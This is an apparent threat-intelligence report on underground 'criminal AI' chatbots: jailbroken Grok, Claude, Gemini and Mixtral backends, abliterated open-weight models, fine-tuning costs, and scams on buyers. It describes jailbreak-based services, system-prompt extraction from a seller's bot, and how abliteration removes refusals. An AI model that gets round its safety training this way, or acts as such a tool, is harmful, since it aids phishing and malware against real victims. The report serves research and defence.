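SecureWorld treats the link to Grok as the best-supported finding because two separate methods led to it. They do support the link to the company, but the two methods gave different versions. The code lists Grok 3, while the chatbot said it was Grok 4. The operators may have upgraded without updating the code's description, or the chatbot may have got its own version wrong, as models often do. The code is the only evidence for Claude. Kriminal charges 15 cents a message for Claude, 50% more than for Grok, but a customer paying the higher price would have no easy way to check that Claude was answering. ThreatDown reports no confirmation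 from xAI or Anthropic, so the case for Kriminal is a little weaker than the one for Xanthorox.

Kriminal's operators pay OpenRouter for access to Llama 3.3, although they could have downloaded the model and run it themselves. They therefore still depend on a company that could close their account.

Kriminal's other suppliers are also ordinary companies. Google Cloud hosts the site, Cloudflare handles its traffic, and NowPayments processes its cryptocurrency payments. The $99 plan includes four named agents for tracing money, developing attacks on software, analysing documents, and deceiving people with false identities. ThreatDown found no sign in the code that the operators had built a model for any of these jobs.

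### The Grok and Mixtral versions of WormGPT

Simonovich examined two later WormGPTs in 2025. There is less evidence that these are jailbroken commercial models than there is for Kriminal, and most of it came from the chatbots themselves. The earlier of the two came from a seller called "xzin0vich", whose Telegram channel had about 7,500 members, and the later one came from "keanu". Both were working chatbots that produced a phishing email and a script for stealing Windows passwords on request.

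Simonovich then used jailbreak techniques on the chatbots to find out which models they ran on. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*, he got keanu's bot to reveal the first 200 tokens it had processed, where a system prompt normally sits. The bot's output named Grok as its underlying model. He later recovered a system prompt, and a few days after that a different one, in which the seller had tried to stop the bot from revealing its instructions. It seems more likely that the prompt really changed than that the chatbot made one of them up, because a seller who had noticed the leak might well have added such an instruction.

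Simonovich concluded that keanu was sending requests to xAI's API with a jailbreak in the system prompt. His evidence is less conclusive than Google's confirmation was for Xanthorox, but there is no obvious reason why a bot instructed to play WormGPT would falsely name Grok.

The best evidence that xzin0vich's bot used Mixtral was a line in the recovered prompt telling it to answer as WormGPT and not as the standard Mixtral model. A seller would gain nothing by putting a false model name in a prompt that customers weren't supposed to see, but could have copied the prompt from somebody who used Mixtral and kept it after changing models. Simonovich also got the bot to describe technical features that match Mixtral's design, such as using two "experts", or specialised parts of the network, for each token. This is weaker evidence, because Mistral AI has published the design and another model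 could have learned about it from the internet. Simonovich is highly confident in the identification, which is probably correct.

Even if the model was Mixtral, the finding doesn't show where it was running. Mistral AI released Mixtral's weights, so xzin0vich could have run it on a rented or private machine connected to the Telegram bot. They could also have paid Mistral AI or another hosting company for API access. Customers would see the same bot either way. The Record points out that a service using xAI's API may be easier to stop, because xAI could look for the seller's system prompt and revoke the key. A private copy of Mixtral would have no key to revoke. Neither xAI nor Mistral AI answered questions from The Record or CyberScoop, so the location remains unknown.

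The Mixtral bot therefore counts only provisionally as a resold commercial model. Simonovich suggests that the seller also fine-tuned it on criminal data, but he reports no test of this. If he is right, a private copy is more likely.

### How common is this route?

Investigators chose these services because they looked interesting, so the cases can't show what share of the market works this way. Lin and colleagues come closest to a count. Of the seven services in their study with an identified backend, all but FreedomGPT used OpenAI's models.

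Of the six services, XXXGPT and EscapeGPT used jailbreaks, both on GPT-3.5. The three that used Davinci models didn't need them, and the researchers list no jailbreak for BadGPT. CodeGPT and MakerGPT, which have no backend in the count, sold jailbreak prompts that buyers would have to use with a model they chose themselves.

Six of the seven services used OpenAI's models, but seven is a very small sample. Even if the researchers had drawn the services at random, a 95% confidence interval for the share using OpenAI would run from about 42% to almost 100%. They had to take what sellers would supply, which may add bias that the interval doesn't include. The count also dates from 2023, when OpenAI's models were the obvious choice.

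Of the 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT in Lin and colleagues' study, 196 (99%) used commercial models. GPT-3.5 accounted for 174, Claude-instant for 14, GPT-4 for six and Claude-2-100k for two. The other two projects used Pygmalion-13B. But the 99% mostly reflects which models those two websites offered. Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was popular because it had no query limit and because people had published more jailbreaks for it than for other models.

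More recent evidence covers fewer services but newer models. ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* mapped the suppliers of four storefronts in June 2026: Kriminal, Xanthorox, DadGPT and a site using the WormGPT name. It used each site's web code, internet address records and security headers, which include a list of outside addresses that a visitor's browser may contact. The suppliers it identified included xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenRouter, and the hosting companies Cloudflare, Vercel and Google Cloud.

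A company's place on that list doesn't always mean that its model answers customers. For example, Google Cloud hosts Kriminal's website, but that hosting doesn't involve Gemini. Alibaba rents out servers and also develops AI models, and Meta's Llama can run on anyone's hardware. Address records can show who hosts a site but not what its server does with a message. The mapping is strongest where the code describes what a supplier does, as in Kriminal's case. Investigators had already linked two of the mapped services to commercial models before ThreatDown published, so only DadGPT and another WormGPT were new.

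The map shows that Xanthorox still had a storefront in June 2026, four months after Google announced that it had disabled the accounts behind the service. The storefront doesn't prove that the chatbot still worked, but a seller with several suppliers could keep operating after losing one.

Beyond its four cases, ThreatDown says that most "criminal AI" is a wrapper, a reseller or vaporware, and that models criminals trained from scratch are "vanishingly rare". It doesn't say how many services it checked. Ciancaglini and Sancho reach a similar judgement from years of watching the same forums. They write that by the end of 2025, new brands no longer appeared every week and the market had begun to settle around a handful of sellers of "jailbreak-as-a-service". They had seen no homegrown models on criminals' own infrastructure, but their detailed technical evidence comes mainly from Xanthorox.

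Writing in June 2026, Rapid7 agrees with Ciancaglini and Sancho that most services don't use original models, but it considers the market less settled, describing it as volatile and full of short-lived names. It also counts fine-tuned open-weight models among the usual products, which Ciancaglini and Sancho don't, so the companies disagree on how much of the market consists of jailbroken commercial models.

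Newer examples fit the pattern. KawaiiGPT, the free program on GitHub, relies on DeepSeek, Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi-K2, according to Ciancaglini and Sancho. In July 2026, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that a Russian-speaking seller had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. In December, experts told the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti that people who buy special "hacking AI" on the darknet are overpaying for ordinary, safe models (*В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов*, 2026).

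### Why sellers rent, and what it costs them

The most obvious reason to use a commercial model is quality. Sancho and colleagues argue that models a seller could run locally still can't match those of the major providers, and that commercial services also offer the best value for the computing power they use. Ciancaglini and Sancho say that none of the uncensored models on Hugging Face was as powerful as the Gemini model behind Xanthorox. Both judgements date from 2025, and open-weight models have improved a lot since. The gap also matters less for phishing emails, which a small model can write passably, than for long programs that have to work, which are much harder.

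Renting a model through an API also suits a small business, because the seller pays only when somebody sends a message. A seller who runs a large model privately has to pay for powerful machines even if nobody subscribes. Xanthorox's seller had sold at least 13 subscriptions when Scientific American wrote about the service, and the price had risen from $200 to $300 a month. Thirteen customers paying at once would bring in between $2,600 and $3,900 a month. That might cover API charges and some rented hardware, but it could not pay for training a model to compete with Gemini.

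A seller could also avoid running their own hardware by using hosted open-weight models. Kriminal's operators already had an OpenRouter account, but they made Grok their main model. They may have thought Grok gave better answers or that their jailbreak worked better on it, but nobody has reported their reasons.

The jailbreak itself can be free. Lin and colleagues found that EscapeGPT, which charged $64.98 a month, used a prompt resembling one already available on a public jailbreak-sharing site. They also found that public jailbreaks could produce malicious content very similar to that of the paid services. Buyers pay the markup mostly for convenience, and also for some separation between their name and the model's provider.

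In return, the seller is subject to the provider's rules and could lose the account. A jailbreak doesn't remove the model's refusal training, so it can fail, and a seller who doesn't control the model can't guarantee a promise of "no filters". When Lin and colleagues asked the free projects for phishing websites, about 48% of the responses on FlowGPT and 55% on Poe were refusals on ethical grounds. The researchers had selected these projects because they would produce malicious content at least some of the time.

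Sellers may also limit what they offer for fear of being discovered. Sancho and colleagues think Xanthorox lacked web access because Google could have noticed a customer's model visiting criminal sites. They argue that the more detailed a malicious request is, the more likely the provider is to flag it, which gives sellers a reason to restrict their customers. Xanthorox's seller forbade customers to make phishing sites or copies of bank websites, and threatened to close the account of anyone who tried. The seller said this was to comply with the law, but it could also have helped protect the seller's access to Gemini.

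Kriminal's live search suggests that the method allows web access. Its operators buy search from Tavily, so the AI provider doesn't have to supply it. Xanthorox's seller could therefore have left its internet switch broken out of caution, as Sancho and colleagues believe, or could simply have failed to get it working.

Renting a commercial model also conflicts with the privacy that sellers promise. Xanthorox's buyers paid $300 a month partly for privacy, but the seller was passing their requests to one of the companies they were probably trying to avoid.

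## Which services run on open-weight models, and has anyone trained a criminal model?

Some services run on open-weight models, and FreedomGPT is the best-documented example. A seller who runs such a model on their own machine avoids the main risks of renting a commercial one. Evidence that criminals have trained their own models is much weaker. The most famous claim, that the original WormGPT was trained on malware, came from its seller, and nobody outside the project is known to have verified it.

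### Four meanings of "our own model"

A seller who advertises "our own model" could mean any of four things, which take very different amounts of work:

| What the seller did | Skill and data | Computing | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a system prompt to an open-weight model | Basic programming, no data | Enough to run the model, or an account with a hosting company | The recovered prompt and a match with the unaltered model |
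| Used an abliterated or otherwise uncensored model | Basic programming for a ready-made one, some machine-learning skill to make one | Enough to run the model | The model file, or a download link that leads to it |
| Fine-tuned a model on criminal material | Machine-learning skill and a well-prepared set of examples | From a few hours on one rented AI chip | The altered weights and the training data, or knowledge that the original model lacks |
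| Trained a model from scratch | A specialist team and trillions of words of text | About a thousand AI chips for weeks | Weights that descend from no known model, or training records |

The computing needed for training depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. A common rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Fine-tuning a 6-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words, takes 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in two and a half hours, and at $2 an hour the seller would pay $5. Training a 120-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The same chip would need 1.2 million hours, which would cost $2.4 million.

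The speed and price are round figures, and neither total includes staff or failed attempts. But the second job is nearly half a million times larger than the first, so even with better figures, a small seller could afford to fine-tune a model but not to train a large one from scratch. The harder part of fine-tuning is preparing the data, because somebody has to collect examples, discard those that don't work and usually pair each of the rest with a suitable request.

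Criminal fine-tuning is also hard to prove from outside. A chatbot's ability to write malware isn't evidence of it, since an uncensored model that anyone can download would do the same. A better test is whether the chatbot knows things that the original model doesn't. If a seller claimed to have trained Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a private malware collection, an investigator could ask both the service and the unaltered Qwen about programs in that collection. If only the service answered correctly, fine-tuning might be the reason, but the investigator would still have to rule out that the chatbot had searched the web or a document store.

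At the other extreme, some open-weight models may need little more than a system prompt. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, reports that Anthropic found weak safeguards in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, so it stands to benefit from that conclusion.

Security companies can blur these differences too. Unit 42 calls WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT "purpose-built" models but leaves open whether KawaiiGPT has a custom model, as claimed. It probably doesn't, since Ciancaglini and Sancho linked the program to other companies' models. Unit 42 also reproduced an update in which KawaiiGPT's creator discusses running costs and developments involving "Grok / Claude". WormGPT 4's developers offer buyers its full source code, which might reveal its backend, but Unit 42 describes only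 tests of the chatbot.

### Why removing refusals adds no knowledge

Fine-tuning and abliteration can both stop a model from refusing, but only fine-tuning can also teach it something new. The model may learn some new techniques if the training examples contain them, but if the examples only show a chatbot complying with requests, it mostly learns to comply. Cisco Talos describes a version of fine-tuning in which someone removes the safety training from a published set of examples and uses the rest to fine-tune a base model, which has learned to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant.

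Abliteration is a way to suppress a model's refusals without further training. As a model processes a request, each stage produces a list of thousands of numbers. In many models, these lists differ in a consistent way between requests that the model refuses and requests that it accepts. Researchers can treat that difference as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Abliteration edits the weights so that the model can no longer shift the numbers in that direction, while aiming to leave everything else unchanged.

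The edited model therefore has no information or skills that the original lacked. If the original's training data didn't cover a software flaw discovered last month, removing the model's refusals won't add that information. Nor will it improve a model that is bad at programming. A criminal can still gain a lot, because the edited model will provide information that the original refused to give.

Lin and colleagues found that the two Davinci models produced better malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites than Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored did. All four models hardly refused anything, so the Davinci models' advantage probably came mostly from greater ability.

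Some criminals have noticed the same problem. *LLM attack workflows*, by the security company Cyberoo, describes forum users complaining that uncensored models, including versions of Qwen, invented functions and software libraries and wrote code that didn't compile. Removing the refusals may not have caused these errors, since ordinary models make them too, but a careless edit can also damage a model.

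### FreedomGPT

Lin and colleagues followed the download link in FreedomGPT's code to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, a free version of Llama 2 from a developer called Tap. FreedomGPT's advertising called its model Liberty, which could suggest an original product, and compared the service to ChatGPT "without censorship". FreedomGPT charged $10 for 100 messages and offered a free sample. It had a public website and a GitHub page, and somebody also advertised it on Hack Forums.

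That link shows which model FreedomGPT supplied for offline use, but not which one answered customers online. The classifier's match with the same model is some evidence about the online service. It would be weak alone, but together with the link it makes FreedomGPT the best-supported case of a service running on an uncensored open-weight model.

When discussing prices, Lin and colleagues group FreedomGPT with WormGPT as services that use fine-tuning. This could easily mislead readers about FreedomGPT, because its operators didn't need to train anything. They could offer the version of Llama 2 that Tap had already adapted and published.

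Using an open-weight model also protected FreedomGPT from OpenAI's decisions. It was still working in March 2024, two months after OpenAI disabled three competing services by retiring the Davinci models. XXXGPT, which rented GPT-3.5, was still working too, so a service that depends on a provider doesn't always fail quickly.

### Did the original WormGPT learn from malware?

The usual account of WormGPT is that it ran on GPT-J and that its makers fine-tuned the model on malware-related data. The SlashNext write-up that Security Boulevard republished presents the use of GPT-J as fact but says the malware training "allegedly" took place.

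Later accounts kept only some of this caution. Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminal AI tool WormGPT produces ‘unsettling’ results* called the malware training "not fully confirmed". Unit 42 attributes the fine-tuning to the creator's claims and says the data "allegedly" included malware code, descriptions of software attacks and phishing templates, but then states as fact that this data trained the model in criminals' methods. Information Security Buzz calls the original WormGPT "a defanged version of ChatGPT", which contradicts the GPT-J claim.

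SlashNext's published test, in which WormGPT wrote an email about a fraudulent invoice, can't confirm or refute either claim. According to ReversingLabs, GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, and the research group EleutherAI developed it using 825 gigabytes of training data. EleutherAI released it as a base model without training it to refuse requests, so the email is no evidence that anyone fine-tuned WormGPT for crime.

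The quality of the email is slightly more informative. Base models like GPT-J are not very good at following instructions, so if WormGPT did use GPT-J, somebody had probably fine-tuned it to act as a chatbot. But that training need not have involved malware. Developers had already published versions of GPT-J that could follow instructions, such as Dolly from the software company Databricks.

SlashNext also listed features including unlimited characters, memory of earlier messages and code formatting. These reveal little about the model, because they depend largely on the software around it. GPT-J can handle only 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,500 words, so "unlimited" could not have described GPT-J itself.

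Lin and colleagues' classifier included GPT-J among its candidates, so they could have used it for a more rigorous test, but they paid for WormGPT and never received access.

The seller also told Krebs on Security that other coders were contributing, that only 30 to 35 percent of the work was his, and that the model had become "5 or 6 times better" at learning and answering accurately since its release. The claimed improvement means little without a test that others could repeat.

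The claim that WormGPT was built on GPT-J is fairly believable, because a seller trying to exaggerate would have had little reason to name a small, two-year-old model. The fine-tuning is plausible too, since the computing could have cost very little. But nobody has published the training data, the altered weights or a comparison with ordinary GPT-J. Investigators might still be able to check if a customer bought the €5,000 private installation and kept the files. Until then, the criminal fine-tuning is unverified, and WormGPT shouldn't count as a known example of it.

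### Luciferus

Luciferus is a more recent service whose seller claims to have an original model. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* describes the service, and *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports the details. Researchers at Sophos, a security company, spotted the advertisement on the hacking forum Exploit on 24 August 2026. A user called "Optimus_Prime", who had joined in April and published 21 posts, was offering Luciferus as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The post promised answers "without moral or ethical restrictions" from a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters.

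Sophos could not verify the model or any of the advertisement's claims about performance and privacy. Its researchers assessed "with low confidence" that Luciferus was built on Qwen. In threat-intelligence reports, "low confidence" usually means the evidence is thin or has other reasonable explanations. Markovic doesn't say what the evidence was.

The researchers also warned that sellers' claims to have proprietary models can be misleading. At the highest advertised price of $75 a month, the seller would need 32,000 monthly payments to recover the roughly $2.4 million estimated above. Renaming an existing model of about the claimed size would be far easier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has been free to download since August 2025. The seller could also have invented the claimed size.

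Sophos says the service "appears" to rely on an uncensored local model. That is possible, but as with the Mixtral-based WormGPT, identifying the model wouldn't show where it runs. Alibaba also offers some Qwen models only through its API.

Markovic describes tools like Luciferus as having no safeguards from the start, unlike jailbroken versions of ChatGPT and Claude, which can stop working when the provider fixes the weakness. If the model is Qwen, though, somebody would have had to remove its safeguards or get around them with a prompt, because Alibaba trains Qwen's chat models to refuse some requests. A seller with a private, uncensored copy would still have the advantage Markovic describes, because Alibaba could not change that copy.

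The prices on the forum and on the service's website didn't match:

| Forum advertisement | Luciferus website |
|---|---|
| Inquisitor, $35 a month | Junior, $22 |
| Archdevil, $55 a month | Middle, $34.75 |
| Prince of Darkness, $75 a month | Pro, $47.14 |

Sophos pointed out the mismatch but did not explain it. Each website price is about 63% of the forum price, so a general discount or a currency conversion could explain the difference. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence of a scam.

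The forum post also offered an "Individual Embodiment", a private model trained on the buyer's own data, with dedicated computing power and priced according to the buyer's needs. The website didn't mention this service. It is the part of the offer most relevant to criminal fine-tuning, but the advertisement doesn't show that the seller has ever trained a model for anyone.

In the only test Sophos reported, its researchers asked the Junior version of Luciferus for a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control somebody else's computer. The chatbot explained in Russian how the program would communicate and carry out commands, then supplied Python source code, which the researchers did not run or verify. The test shows that Luciferus was a working chatbot and would answer at least one direct request for malware. Like GhostGPT's phishing email, the answer provides almost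 no evidence of who made the model.

### How many uncensored models are there?

A seller who wants an uncensored model has thousands to choose from. In July 2026, ThreatDown searched Hugging Face and found 6,644 models that their publishers had labelled "abliterated", "uncensored", "heretic", "decensored" or "unfiltered". According to ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026), these models had more than 22 million downloads in one 30-day period.

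The number of new releases also nearly tripled, from 672 models in the last quarter of 2025 to 1,994 in the second quarter of 2026, based on adding up ThreatDown's monthly figures. Monthly releases went from 89 in October 2025 to 822 in April 2026, then fell to 561 in May and rose to 611 in June.

In *« Il fera tout ce que vous lui demanderez »*, Baba Aissa (2026) reported in August that uncensored versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 had quickly multiplied on Hugging Face after its release. ThreatDown says that abliteration requires specialist knowledge but that people who download the finished models need none. Those who publish the models may need less than ThreatDown suggests, because a free program, also called "heretic", automates the edit.

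The figure of 6,644 is only a rough guide to how many different models are available. Publishers often upload the same model in several compressed sizes, which inflates the count, but a search for five labels also misses uncensored models with other names. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had already counted more than 11,000 uncensored models in 2025. Publishers choose the labels themselves, and ThreatDown doesn't report testing whether the models still refuse requests. By either count, these models are a tiny part of Hugging Face, which Cisco Talos had earlier said hosted over 1.8 million models.

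The download figure is harder to interpret because Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, not people. One person might download five versions to compare them, a rented server might fetch the same model every time it starts, and automated software tests can add many more downloads. The count can also understate the number of users, since one download can be used to run a chatbot that has thousands of customers, and people can share copies privately.

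Most people who download these models may not be criminals. Some want to write violent or sexual fiction, or to ask about drugs or medicine without getting a lecture. Security professionals may want a model to help test the defences of a company that has hired them. WhiteRabbitNeo, an uncensored model that Cisco Talos describes as popular with cybercriminals, is marketed as a tool for security teams. ThreatDown puts its figures under the heading "Millions of malicious models", but it counted thousands, and a model that doesn't refuse requests isn't necessarily malicious.

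The download total alone isn't enough to estimate how many users are criminals. In an example with invented rates, each user accounts for ten downloads, so 22 million downloads represent 2.2 million users. If one user in 10,000 is a criminal, there are 220 criminals, close to the roughly 200 customers that WormGPT's seller claimed. If one in 100 is, there are 22,000.

### Evidence from criminals' own use

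Leaked chats from The Gentlemen, a ransomware group, are more direct evidence of what criminals do with open-weight models. The group, which locks victims' files and demands payment, publicly claimed 328 victims between January and mid-May 2026. Its administrator acknowledged the leak on 4 May, according to Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026).

*Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026), by the threat-intelligence company KELA, found that one member of the ransomware group had shared an abliterated version of Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion parameters and praised its "complete absence of refusals". Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) dates this to April. KELA interprets it as interest in "malicious LLM variants". But the member was recommending a ready-made model that anyone could download, and the chats KELA describes don't show the group altering it.

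Another member suggested renting graphics processors and using Qwen 3.5 to search hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. KELA reports only the suggestion, but Ransom-ISAC reports in its timeline that the group rented a processor. The purpose was to analyse data with an existing model, not to train a new one.

The group may already have owned suitable hardware. Check Point Research reports that a member had set up a password-guessing server with an RTX 5090, a powerful consumer graphics card. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory. A 35-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter takes up about 18 gigabytes, so the card could probably run it.

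Members did not treat AI as a replacement for skill. The administrator said he used AI to build a control panel in three days, but stressed that somebody still had to understand the output and correct it by hand. Members also discussed using several ordinary models, including DeepSeek and Kimi, for coding and technical questions.

Check Point Research obtained only about 44 megabytes of the leaked data, while a screenshot from the seller showed about 16 gigabytes. The group could therefore have trained a model that doesn't appear in these chats. But it seems odd that a member would enthusiastically recommend a publicly downloadable model if the group had a better one of its own.

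Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports that researchers watched an attacker abandon a model with guardrails and switch to an uncensored version, which completed the task. As with The Gentlemen, this shows a criminal using an uncensored model but not training one on criminal material. The sellers of Luciferus and Xanthorox advertise custom training, but this isn't evidence that anyone has trained a criminal model, because no one has examined a model from either offer.

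Better open-weight models may also make criminal fine-tuning less worthwhile. Risky Business' *Open weight model advances make the Mythos debate moot* discusses an unskilled attacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and argues that the attacker could now automate the work just as well with Qwen 3.6 on a private machine. If that is right, many criminals would gain more by waiting for the next free model than by fine-tuning an old one.

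Fine-tuning could still help with narrow, repetitive jobs, such as imitating one company's emails or sorting a particular kind of stolen record. A gang that trained a model for such a job would have no reason to advertise it, so outsiders would probably learn about it only through another leak or a police seizure.

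## Which services are scams on their buyers?

Some sellers take buyers' money and give them nothing. The best-documented cases date from 2023, when researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT and received access to none of the three. This kind of fraud is probably common, but nobody has measured how common it is.

A seller can also deliver an ordinary model that still refuses criminal requests or lacks the advertised functions. Other sellers, such as those behind Xanthorox and Kriminal, deliver a chatbot that does answer criminal requests but lie about who made it. Their customers get a working tool without the promised privacy and may never discover the lie.

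It can be hard to tell a scam from a bad product. A jailbreak that worked when the seller advertised it may stop working when the provider updates the model. The customer is then paying for a chatbot that refuses their requests, even if the seller meant to deliver what they promised.

### Payments that bought nothing

Lin and colleagues asked each seller for a free trial copy first and paid only if they didn't get one. They obtained nine of the 14 services this way. The other five are the main evidence that some sellers don't deliver:

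| Service | Advertised price per month | What happened to the researchers | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | €109 | Paid, received nothing | Forum users reported the same; SlashNext had tested a working version in July 2023 |
| FraudGPT | €90 | Paid, received nothing | Forum users reported scams; Cisco Talos got a login that didn't work |
| BlackhatGPT | $199 | Paid, received nothing | TrendAI found a working wrapper behind the seller's demonstration |
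| DarkBERT | $90 | Seller refused the sale | Forum users reported scams |
| DarkBARD | $80 | Obtained no copy | Forum users reported scams |

The evidence of a scam is strongest for FraudGPT. Two research teams and several forum users had bad experiences with it. The seller supplied a useless login and then asked for more money, which looks more like fraud than a technical fault. Forum complaints alone would be weaker evidence, since a rival could invent them.

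The other failures are harder to interpret. TrendAI connected to BlackhatGPT, so its seller had a working product at some point, but Lin and colleagues paid for it and got nothing. The seller may have stopped running the service but left the payment page up, or may have kept the money without sending a login because sending one would bring no further income. A failed purchase therefore shows that one buyer didn't get what they paid for, but not that the product never existed.

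WormGPT's makers closed the original service on 8 August 2023, so anyone who paid after that date would have been paying for a product no longer on sale. The researchers might also have paid an imitator. They list a higher price than the €60 to €100 a month that Simonovich gives for the original, although the seller could have raised the price.

A seller might also withhold access from a buyer who seems to be a researcher or a police officer. Lin and colleagues think this explains some of their difficulties, and it fits DarkBERT, whose seller became alarmed at their questions and took no money. But a seller with no product would also have good reason to avoid detailed questions. Suspicion is a less convincing explanation for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT. Their websites promised to email access automatically as soon as a cryptocurrency payment went through, and an automatic system wouldn't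 normally check who the buyer was.

All five failures were among the eight services that charged by the month, while the researchers obtained all six that charged a single price or charged by the message. If the failures had fallen at random among the 14 services, the chance of all five being monthly subscriptions would be about 3%. That isn't strong evidence, because anyone who looks through a small table for patterns will probably find one. But the pattern has a plausible explanation. Several of the one-off purchases were program code or jailbreak prompts, which cost nothing to copy, so the seller gained little by withholding them. A subscription commits the seller to running a service and paying for its answers.

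### One leaked service and the December 2026 headlines

Vedomosti reported a different problem, in which buyers do receive a model but overpay for an ordinary, safe one. Its evidence almost certainly came from a study by Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and the AI Talent Hub at ITMO University. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) covered the study on the same day and named both organisations.

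The technical evidence concerns a single service. Its source code had leaked, and the analysts found that it used an open-weight model from Mistral AI with a system prompt to act like an AI without restrictions. The model prepared its answers from publicly available articles on cybersecurity. The seller advertised automatic port scanning, which looks for ways into a computer over a network, and the generation of polymorphic viruses, which change their own code to avoid detection. Kommersant reports that neither function existed and that the service did little more than retell public material.

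The analysts' finding about this service is probably sound because they had the source code. But neither Kommersant nor Positive Technologies' own summary names the service, so others can't easily check whether they have already tested it. Neither reports whether the analysts asked the chatbot for malware or phishing emails. The missing functions show that buyers were cheated, but the code alone doesn't show how often the model would have refused their requests, so calling the service "safe" may be too generous.

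More than 4,000 people had registered with the service, and about 200 of them (fewer than 5%) had paid. Some of the rest may have tried it and decided it was useless, and others may only have been curious.

The wider claim that buyers overpay rests on advertised prices. According to the study, access to such services costs $60 to $700, while CNews, a Russian technology site, puts ordinary AI subscriptions at $20 to $50 a month. Neither Kommersant nor Positive Technologies says whether the underground prices are also monthly. If they are, a buyer pays between 1.2 and 35 times the ordinary price. But an ordinary chatbot may refuse criminal requests, and the subscription may reveal the customer's identity to the provider, so a buyer who got a working jailbreak for $60 might not feel overcharged. The price comparison is stronger evidence of overpaying when the seller adds nothing to the model,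 as with the leaked service.

Sellers had been passing off ordinary models as hacking AI since 2023, before the Vedomosti headline described them as having "begun" to do so. The leaked code is the new evidence of this practice.

### Famous names, different sellers

A well-known name helps a fraudulent seller because the buyer has already heard that the product works. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, found several operators using the name WormGPT. According to CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026), some collect payments and provide no service.

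*Infosecurity Europe: AI-Powered Cybercrime Tools Surge on Dark Web* (Muncaster, 2026), an Infosecurity Magazine article, covers the same research through a conference talk by Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser, but gives WormGPT as an example of a new AI system built from scratch. This is probably a loose summary, because even the original seller said that WormGPT ran on GPT-J, and the later versions that Simonovich examined appeared to use Grok and Mixtral. CSO Online's description of WormGPT as a name used by several unrelated operators fits this evidence much better.

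Ciancaglini and Sancho also found several Telegram channels and FlowGPT chatbots using the WormGPT name. One website asked visitors to invest in what it called a "next-generation unconstrained LLM". An investor would have even less to inspect than a customer, because the product didn't exist yet, but the researchers didn't show that the offer was a fraud.

Less famous brand names are also an unreliable guide to whether a service is a scam. Rapid7 lists DarkGPT, EscapeGPT, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT, XXXGPT and BadGPT among brands to treat with caution, and says that many such services are "scam-of-the-month" offers on Telegram costing a few dozen dollars. Lin and colleagues obtained working copies of all six in 2023. Both accounts could be right, because WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired the Davinci models, and anyone could have used the names since. Rapid7 also says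 that some of these small services do answer without restrictions.

Sharing a name also protects sellers of poor products, because a buyer who reads a complaint about "WormGPT" can't tell which seller it concerns.

### Why fraud pays

Before paying, a buyer often can't see whether a chatbot works, let alone which model it uses. If the seller disappears, the buyer has nobody to complain to outside the criminal market. They could hardly ask a court to enforce the sale of a phishing tool, and they probably know the seller only by a username. If they paid in cryptocurrency, no bank can reverse the charge.

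An example with invented numbers shows when a seller would earn more by cheating. Suppose a subscription costs $100 a month and each customer uses $30 of API access a month. An honest seller makes $70 from a customer who stays one month and $140 from one who stays two. A seller who delivers nothing keeps the full $100 from each victim. Cheating therefore pays better if most customers would leave after a month, or if the API provider is likely to close the seller's account before then. Honest service pays better if customers stay and recommend it to others.

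A seller can escape a bad reputation by changing names, which makes reputation a weaker deterrent to cheating. Rapid7 describes most "GPT" labels as disposable and says that sellers use new ones to avoid takedowns or rebuild credibility after a service fails. Selling through several channels could also protect a seller from angry customers. Muncaster reports Kaiser's point that if Telegram bans a channel, the forum thread remains, and if the authorities seize the forum, the website is still there. Kaiser was describing how the market survives disruption, rather than how sellers avoid complaints.

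The people most likely to pay may also be the worst at judging what they are buying. ThreatDown argues that a free uncensored model on a criminal's own machine is an easy choice over GhostGPT at $50 a week. Anyone who can run the free model has little reason to risk paying. That leaves beginners as a larger share of the buyers, and CNews describes those who buy disguised ordinary models as novice attackers. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found forum users asking each other for help with setup and access, which suggests that many of them would struggle to check a seller's technical claims.

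### How buyers check a seller

The most useful way to check whether a service is a scam is to try it. In 2023, the sellers of XXXGPT, FreedomGPT and DarkGPT offered free trial copies, and Lin and colleagues got two of the nine services they studied this way. Forum users call these "vouch copies" because the seller hopes the recipient will vouch for the product. Some sellers put their vouch copies on Poe, and the researchers found that these stayed available from July 2023 to March 2024 even though they broke the site's rules.

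Many newer services have a permanent free version. Kaiser said in a talk covered by Computer Weekly that WormGPT's core product, for example, is free and customers pay for advanced functions. A free version protects buyers from sellers who have no product, but it doesn't let them test the paid functions. The seller of a basic chatbot could still charge for a virus generator that doesn't exist.

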